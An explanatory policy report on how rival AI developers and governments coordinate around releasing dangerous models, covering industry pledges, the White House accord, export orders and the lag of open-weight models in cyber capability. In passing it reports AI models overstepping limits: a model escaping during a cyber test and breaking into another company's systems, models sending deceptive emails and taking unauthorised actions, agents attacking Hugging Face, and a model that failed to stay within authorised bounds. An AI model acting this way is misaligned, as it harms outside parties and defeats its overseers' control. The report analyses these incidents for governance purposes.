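Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that could let an attacker read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one person worked on it full time.

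Thousands of companies would have lost far more from a serious flaw in OpenSSL than it would have cost to employ another developer, but each could use the software without paying. This free-riding briefly decreased after Heartbleed because the companies all learned of the same risk on the same day.

On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Twelve technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.6 million in total. More companies joined in May. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the OpenSSL code. It also supported OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers, and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronises computers' clocks. It later funded the encryption tool GnuPG and projects that test software for flaws. It also created a badge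 for open-source projects that follow good security practices.

The initiative did what its members had promised, and OpenSSL became a better-staffed project. But the funding was tiny for the number of projects that needed help. At an assumed cost of $150,000 per developer per year, $3.6 million over three years would pay for eight full-time developers for all the software that the internet depends on.

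In 2020 the Linux Foundation brought the initiative's work into a new organisation, OpenSSF. The next year, researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool maintained by volunteers. Microsoft and Google then gave $5 million to start Alpha-Omega in early 2022, and the $12.5 million from AI developers and others followed in March 2026. Companies have tended to give generously when a danger is in the news, which makes it hard for a maintainer to hire someone long term.

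The Core Infrastructure Initiative was also an easy coalition to hold together. A $100,000 contribution was trivial for companies of this size, and none of them had to delay a product or accept a rival's judgement. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether the same companies could keep a harder promise.

### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

INPO had the strongest hold over its members, but it differed from Responsible Care in several ways, so it is difficult to know which difference mattered most. Experience with chemical certification suggests that inspection alone achieves little, and Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure works better when a regulator backs it. The table compares the two programmes with the position of the leading AI developers at the end of 2026.

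| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, 130 companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996 | Yes, 26 companies about 30 years after it began | Mostly met |
| Conduct that other members can see | No, members assessed themselves until 2005 | Yes, through regular inspections by experienced operators | Partly met |
| Costly expulsion | No | Yes, through the loss of insurance | Not met |
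| Outside enforcement | Weak | Strong, because the regulator can close a plant | Partly met |

Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so each can watch the others and would notice if one broke an agreement to hold back a release. The number of suppliers grows once other developers publish open-weight models of similar strength. An agreement among four companies might then have the same weakness as a chemical industry code that leaves out hundreds of polluters.

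Anyone can test a model once it is public, but rivals can't see the models a company is still using in-house, the results of its private safety tests or how carefully it approves customers. A release agreement would need to cover all three. A company could let a competitor's engineers inspect them, as nuclear operators do, but that would reveal its next product to the people most able to copy it.

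Governments can punish an individual developer, as the American order against Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. INPO had more useful government support from a regulator that would act on its warnings about a particular nuclear plant. A group of AI developers would need an agency with enough technical knowledge to judge such a warning and the power to stop a release.

The June order also shows that the developers' shared exposure is weak, because OpenAI could keep selling and perhaps gain some of Anthropic's customers. A nuclear company had much less to gain from a competitor's accident. AI developers would feel more like hostages of each other if a serious attack using one company's model led to restrictions on all of them, or if they had to share the cost of the damage.

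They are furthest from meeting the condition on expulsion, because a developer that left Akrites or a joint release scheme could keep selling its models the next day. Insurers could change this by charging more to cover a developer that no outside group had inspected, and large customers could refuse to buy from one. It would be legally safer for each insurer or customer to decide separately, because rivals that joined together to shut out a competitor would risk an antitrust suit.

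## Have AI developers agreed on common release rules, and who enforces them?

Rival AI developers have no common rule on when to release a dangerous model or who may use it. Since March 2025 they have agreed to share some warnings, promised to bring in outside evaluators and auditors, and asked governments for help. The table compares the five main agreements, letters and pledges.

| Document | Who signed | What it covers | Who checks | Penalty |
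|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | All the Forum's member companies | Voluntary warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Unknown, because the full text is not public | Unknown |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees, with later support from OpenAI and Anthropic | A request that the US government support tools for slowing AI development | Nobody | None |
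| Open letter on cyber defence, August 2026 | Nearly 130 organisations | A call to give hospitals and infrastructure operators the best models | Nobody | None |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators | None known |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's own auditor and board | None |

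### Warnings between rivals

The industry launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI. Meserole (2026), who directs it, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not among them.

The members' agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Members can tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). They can report attempts to break into models or manipulate them. They can also warn of capabilities that might cause large-scale harm, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

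Developers can warn each other about an attacker who moves from one company to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists information about potential threat actors among the things members may share, so Anthropic could use the Forum to warn OpenAI about an applicant it had rejected. Sharing is voluntary, so Anthropic would not have to send the warning. If the attacker applied to xAI, which is not a member, a warning to Forum members would not reach it.

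The Frontier Model Forum says that exchanging collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures has helped its members make their models safer. Outsiders can't check how much members shared or whether one company contributed most of it. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, says that the full agreement is not public and that it is unknown whether or how it is enforced.

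Competition law probably explains part of the agreement's narrow scope. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' lawyers helped define what they could share. Warning other developers about a jailbreak is legally much safer than discussing launch dates with them. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. It also described how a developer might brief the government about a new capability, again by mutual agreement.

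If Anthropic told the other five members that its next model could break into banks, they could start strengthening their own safeguards, but they would have no known right to ask for a delay.

### Two letters that ask governments to act

*Pacing the Frontier* goes further than the Forum because it is about slowing AI development. Employees of several rival developers published it on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

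The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They signed as individuals, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had also helped with the wording.

The letter's signatories call for tools to slow AI development but disagree about what those tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what the tools should look like and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman,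 chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the system voluntarily before the government stepped in.

Schulman's approach would be faster than waiting for a law, but it is the most likely to cause problems under competition law. Because the letter's signers hold such different views, their signatures are good evidence that they worry about the race but weak evidence that they would accept any particular rule.

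A month later, on 27 August, OpenAI published a letter it had organised about a more immediate danger, AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reports nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

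OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wrote that AI developers should provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure operators, as The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported. They also asked governments to spend more on cybersecurity, share intelligence about threats and coordinate the response to attacks, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026).

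The letter is therefore a call for wider access. It is compatible with *Pacing the Frontier*, since a developer can build new models more slowly while giving more defenders access to its existing ones. But an open letter doesn't entitle any hospital to an account, and a developer could claim to have followed it whether it admitted fifty hospitals or five thousand.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

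In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, people from an outside organisation who work inside the company. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported that month.

These evaluators could see a company's unreleased models and private test results without passing its product plans to a rival, as a competitor's engineers might. The value of the pledges depends on whom evaluators may tell when they find a problem. If they can tell only the chief executive, they are giving expert advice, which the company might find harder to ignore if they could also warn a regulator or the other developers. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge.

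Outside testers can also create risks by making mistakes. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a cyber test and broke into another company's systems. The security firm Irregular, which had set up the test incorrectly, said this was the same type of mistake as one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

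In a July test, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Nolan attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators therefore need to contain models at least as well as the developer does.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, accepted a broader set of checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon have not joined the accord, though they share warnings through the Forum. xAI and Nvidia don't belong to the Forum.

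Each signatory promises four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

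The outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording allows the same problem as certification in the chemical industry, because a developer could pass with filters that work as designed but are too weak for the model it is about to release.

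Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The six companies could each hire a different auditor who uses different tests, or they could all hire the same one. Sharing an auditor would make their results easier to compare but expose all six to that auditor's mistakes.

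President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord makes self-regulation the official American response to a series of AI safety failures. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both views are consistent with the text, which suggests that governments might eventually turn its four steps into law.

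The companies set some deadlines for the accord when they met officials on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will monitor their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

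Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year. But the standards will not exist until a month later, so auditors may have little to measure companies against before then, and "internal standards" could mean a different standard at each company.

The officials at the meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). That job could conflict with enforcing the accord, because a company that breaks the accord to release a better model may help the task force meet its main goal.

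### How each company's rules depend on its rivals

AI developers still decide on releases mainly under their own policies. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

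In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so this clause may change.

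Both policies make sense for a single company. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, criminals can use that model, so a developer that withholds its own mostly deprives honest customers.

If every developer copied Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. Yet a close race is also when companies have the strongest reason to take shortcuts.

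A clause like OpenAI's can turn one company's bad decision into several. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The average number that do so is 0.2, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the other three always respond by dropping their safeguards too, the average rises to 0.74, nearly four times as many. OpenAI's conditions should prevent some of this, because the company promises to remain safer than the rival it is responding to, but a developer with a looser clause might not remain safer than its rival.

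Each company also has to judge whether its rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, though it knows much less about them. A developer that wants to launch has a motive to take a pessimistic view of its rival's safeguards. An embedded evaluator with inside access to both companies could make a more reliable judgment.

A common rule would make these clauses less important, because a developer that knew its rivals had to wait would have no reason to loosen its safeguards in response to them. The rule would need to cover every company near the frontier, because a single company that rejected it could give the others a reason to abandon it.

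### OpenAI held back a model on its own

Developers sometimes show restraint without any such rule. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do. No agreement required OpenAI to hold the model back, and no rival is known to have offered to wait as well.

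OpenAI's decision to hold this model back counts against the claim that competition always forces developers to release, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons for it. An AI agent that ignores its limits might delete a customer's files or break into a supplier's network, so the defect threatened the model's potential customers. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and by the end of November it had the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

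Companies find it harder to hold back a model that does exactly what its users ask, even when those users are criminals. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in August is a better example of holding back such a model, because the concern was its hacking ability. The company began releasing it in early September, so the delay lasted weeks.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A policy of trusting each developer's judgement has to allow for both cautious and incautious decisions, often by the same people.

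### Voluntary review before release

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a way for the US government to examine AI models before their release. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

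A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are all voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The review comes before even a restricted release. Under the June order, officials could have had access to Mythos Preview for up to 30 days before Anthropic's Glasswing partners did.

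Officials and companies had argued about how long the government should have for its review. A draft in May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that the best closed models have an eight-month lead. A 90-day review would use up more than a third of the time that lead gives defenders to prepare, a 30-day review about an eighth, and a 14-day review about 6%. The loss is smaller if the government uses those days to find and fix flaws, or if the developer would have spent them on its own tests anyway.

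OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a detailed framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework.

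Companies were reportedly told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. This could reduce the danger from models that a company uses internally before release, which many earlier proposals overlooked, but only for the last month or so. By then, the company may already have been using the model for some time.

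People on both sides of the regulation debate criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The NSA has a reason to keep its tests secret, because a developer who had seen a test could train a model to do badly on it, and an attacker could learn what the agency worries about. The agency could still publish the threshold in general terms, the list of trusted partners and the number of models it had reviewed.

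### The order that cut off Anthropic's customers

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, another part of the government, the Commerce Department, issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Fortune (2026) reported that the department used its national-security export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

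Foreigners in the United States were included because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that this could also affect Anthropic's customers. For example, if an American bank connected its software to one of the models, a foreign employee might use the model without knowing it.

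Anthropic complied but objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company argued that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but people have found ways around the safeguards of many public models, so a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would leave developers with very few models they could sell.

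Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the American organisations that got Mythos 5 back early needed a separate approval. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring wider access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers cannot tell from that explanation what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

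The episode also makes the review seem less voluntary, because a developer that declined one would now have to consider whether the Commerce Department might act against its model after launch. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the June order as voluntary in form but backed by a substantial government apparatus.

Some fear of the government could help developers keep to an agreement, as it did in nuclear power. But export controls apply to foreigners whether their use of a model is safe or dangerous, and in June they also left American hospitals without the two models.

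### Should industry or government take the lead?

In a piece published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Tews argues that industry should lead because threats change within hours. She says a federal agency running Glasswing would still have been drafting comments on Glasswing's confidentiality rules when Anthropic changed them. She wants officials to learn from companies' experience before writing standards. She welcomed the agreements a government testing centre made in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release.

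Tews's argument is strongest for decisions that a company can quickly reverse, such as when partners may share their findings. It is weaker for releasing a model whose harm would fall on outsiders, because knowing the technology best does not give a company a reason to protect them. She herself wants government to set "minimum floors to prevent the worst outcomes", which requires somebody with the power to stop a company that falls below them.

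The R Street Institute objects to restrictions by either companies or officials because small defenders lose out in both cases. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same AI model, and the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix the flaws first. That is true if the bank has enough engineers, but many organisations can find flaws much faster than they can repair them, and equal access would help attackers more than it would help those organisations.

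In a proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren says the government should pay for defenders' access when developers cannot, and help developers coordinate their work. He expects publicly traded companies to find it harder to justify giving expensive models away. That pressure may come soon, since Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a share sale. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

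The June order already includes some of what Ferren wants. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get the strongest models, and it orders a clearinghouse for software flaws, which became Gold Eagle. Public funding would help a small hospital more than any of the industry's letters would. The funding would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, though the government could require recipients to follow common safety rules. Ferren also wants officials and developers to decide together, openly and consistently, when to restrict a model, which the June directive failed to do.

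Only a public authority could force an unwilling company to delay a release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in April, is right that no American regulator had a power designed for this. The article went too far in saying that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos widely, as the Commerce Department showed two months later. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information about their most advanced models, but do not let officials halt a release. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much.

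The article proposes that regulators test a model before its broad release and be able to pause the release if the model crosses a preset threshold. It suggests basing the threshold on harm, as California does with its standard of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A predictable threshold would be fairer than a sudden directive. Because it would apply to every developer at once, no company could use a rival's launch as a reason to go ahead. Regulators would still have to estimate beforehand how much harm a model might do, often relying on the developer's own data.

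The regulator would get involved only when a company wanted to release the model broadly. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test that included an unreleased model. The regulator might also miss a gated release to a few hundred organisations. Embedded evaluators could cover these earlier stages if the law let them report to the regulator.

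Which agency holds the power also matters. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to give oversight of these models to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA can judge a model's hacking skills better than most civilian officials. But it also hacks into foreign systems, so it may not be the best judge of how quickly everyone else should get the tools to keep intruders out.

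## What can a coalition do about capable models from outside it?

No American regulator could have ordered a delay to GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

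A gate covers only the models of the developers who adopt it, whether one or several. Z.ai doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum and didn't sign the White House accord. It could ignore any release date that American developers agreed on.

Suppose four developers agree to restrict access to a new hacking ability for a year, but a fifth company outside the agreement is five months behind and publishes a model with the same ability when it catches up. For the remaining seven months, the agreement would still keep unskilled criminals from using the members' models, but capable attackers could download the outsider's model, as could defenders whom the members had turned away. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described a similar opening in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had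 released GLM-5.2 four days after the American order.

Nobody can take such a release back, because deleting Z.ai's download page would not delete the copies people had already made. The US Treasury has threatened to sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sanctions might discourage a company from publishing its next model and would probably make law-abiding firms stop using the current one, but they would not stop a criminal who already had a copy from using it.

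### How far behind are the open models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models in cyber capability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

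The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. The tasks ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

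The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main one, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

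AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The ranges also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model may stall on a range because it cannot carry out the next step of the attack or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI did not tune the open models for their best performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than the measured one. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, where a dangerous difference would be most likely to appear.

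Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help if the model fails by chance, but not if the task is beyond its ability.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. An earlier study by Lyptus Research estimated that open models lagged 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

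The next strong open model was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the two governments' institutes, placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models, without estimating the lag in months. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

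ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary, and they based their overall score for K3 on this benchmark alone.

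GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI's parent agency estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and found a longer lag. The two estimates may disagree less than they seem to, because they are measured from different dates. When Epoch published its figure on 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared the best open model at the time with closed models from six to seven months earlier, or late March to late April. Four months before GLM-5.3's release is also late April. Both dates are close to the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 April.

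### What a head start is worth

IBM and Red Hat cited a half-life of 358 days for third-party flaws. At that rate, 79% would still be open after a four-month head start (120 days) and 67% after seven months (210 days). Even if access restrictions held perfectly, defenders would have time to close only between a fifth and a third of the flaws.

Mythos Preview's actual lead was probably near the short end. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it released the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. At the same rate of repair, 76% of the flaws would still have been unfixed. The two models were close on at least one measure. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, The Straits Times reported.

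The true share of open flaws could be higher, because the calculation assumes that every fix was ready on the first day, whereas defenders find flaws over several months. If they found them at an even pace over 210 days and each had a fix straight away, 82% would still be open at the end instead of 67%. Many flaws still have no fix at that point, because the maintainers haven't got to them.

It could also be lower. The 358 days apply to businesses that build other people's code into their products, while a browser maker or a cloud company can repair its own software and send the update to everyone within days. Companies also tend to fix the most dangerous flaws first, so a count of all open flaws would overstate the danger.

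Fixes can help an attacker who has an open model. Epoch gave Firefox patches that had not yet reached users to GLM-5.3 and asked it to work out the flaws behind them. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If a repair programme publishes hundreds of fixes and users install them slowly, those users could therefore be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaws.

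The head start begins again with each stronger closed model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range with better security and no route deliberately left open for the attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so if open models lag by four to seven months, one of that strength would arrive between January and April 2027. However, AISI warned in July that the past lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

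### The case for models that defenders can run themselves

Supporters of open weights can concede that attackers benefit and still argue that defenders lose more when a few companies decide who may use the best tools. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, which it presented as a challenge to Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's view that advanced tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to a handful of companies with closed models.

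A model that runs on a defender's own computers is also more dependable. Its original developer cannot withdraw it, change it without notice or raise the price, and a foreign government cannot order it switched off. A security team can adapt the model to its own systems and examine its internal workings, which some safety research requires.

Privacy matters even more during an emergency. A company that investigates a break-in has to examine stolen passwords, customer records and details of flaws it hasn't fixed. If it runs the model on its own computers, it doesn't have to send any of that to another company.

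In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, had to investigate a break-in to its own systems. Closed models refused to help with the analysis. Investigators have to show a model the intruder's commands and code, which a filter can misclassify as preparations for another attack. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, which was several months behind the best closed models but more useful here because it did the analysis.

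The Hugging Face case is the best practical example in favor of open weights, though it is partly an argument for better filters. Anthropic's lowest tier of approved access now covers incident response, and a company that already had that approval might not have needed another model. But a company that applies after a break-in may wait two days for a decision. Hugging Face also had staff who work with open models every day. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and few hospitals have the hardware or staff to run it, so open weights would help them mostly through a service run by someone else.

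The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has defended open models, arguing that the danger is smaller than people feared. In early autumn he said the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but no sudden change in the level of danger. A series of critical disclosures then led people to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) said he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

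His strongest point is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone who used Epoch's Firefox exploit would still have to lure people to a malicious website. October's disclosures are hard to interpret either way, because defenders also produce more disclosures when they search harder.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, the largest coalition for open models, on 27 July 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and Dell among the founders and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance wants to develop open tools for securing AI systems, and to use open technology to repair and disclose software flaws, building on the work of Akrites and OpenSSF. It also wants regulators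 to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

The three absent companies have taken different positions on open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI had just signed a separate industry letter supporting it, while Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). All three belong to Akrites, so their reports of flaws can still reach the same repair team as the alliance's reports. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since companies that run their own models need chips.

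Alliance members contributed several tools at the launch. NVIDIA provided NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test, trace and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Microsoft offered MDASH, which uses several agents to find possible flaws and debate whether they are real, SiliconANGLE reported. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a safe file format for model weights, and HPE contributed software that verifies the identity of programs. Safetensors and HPE's software predate the alliance, so less of the launch was new than the list of tools suggests.

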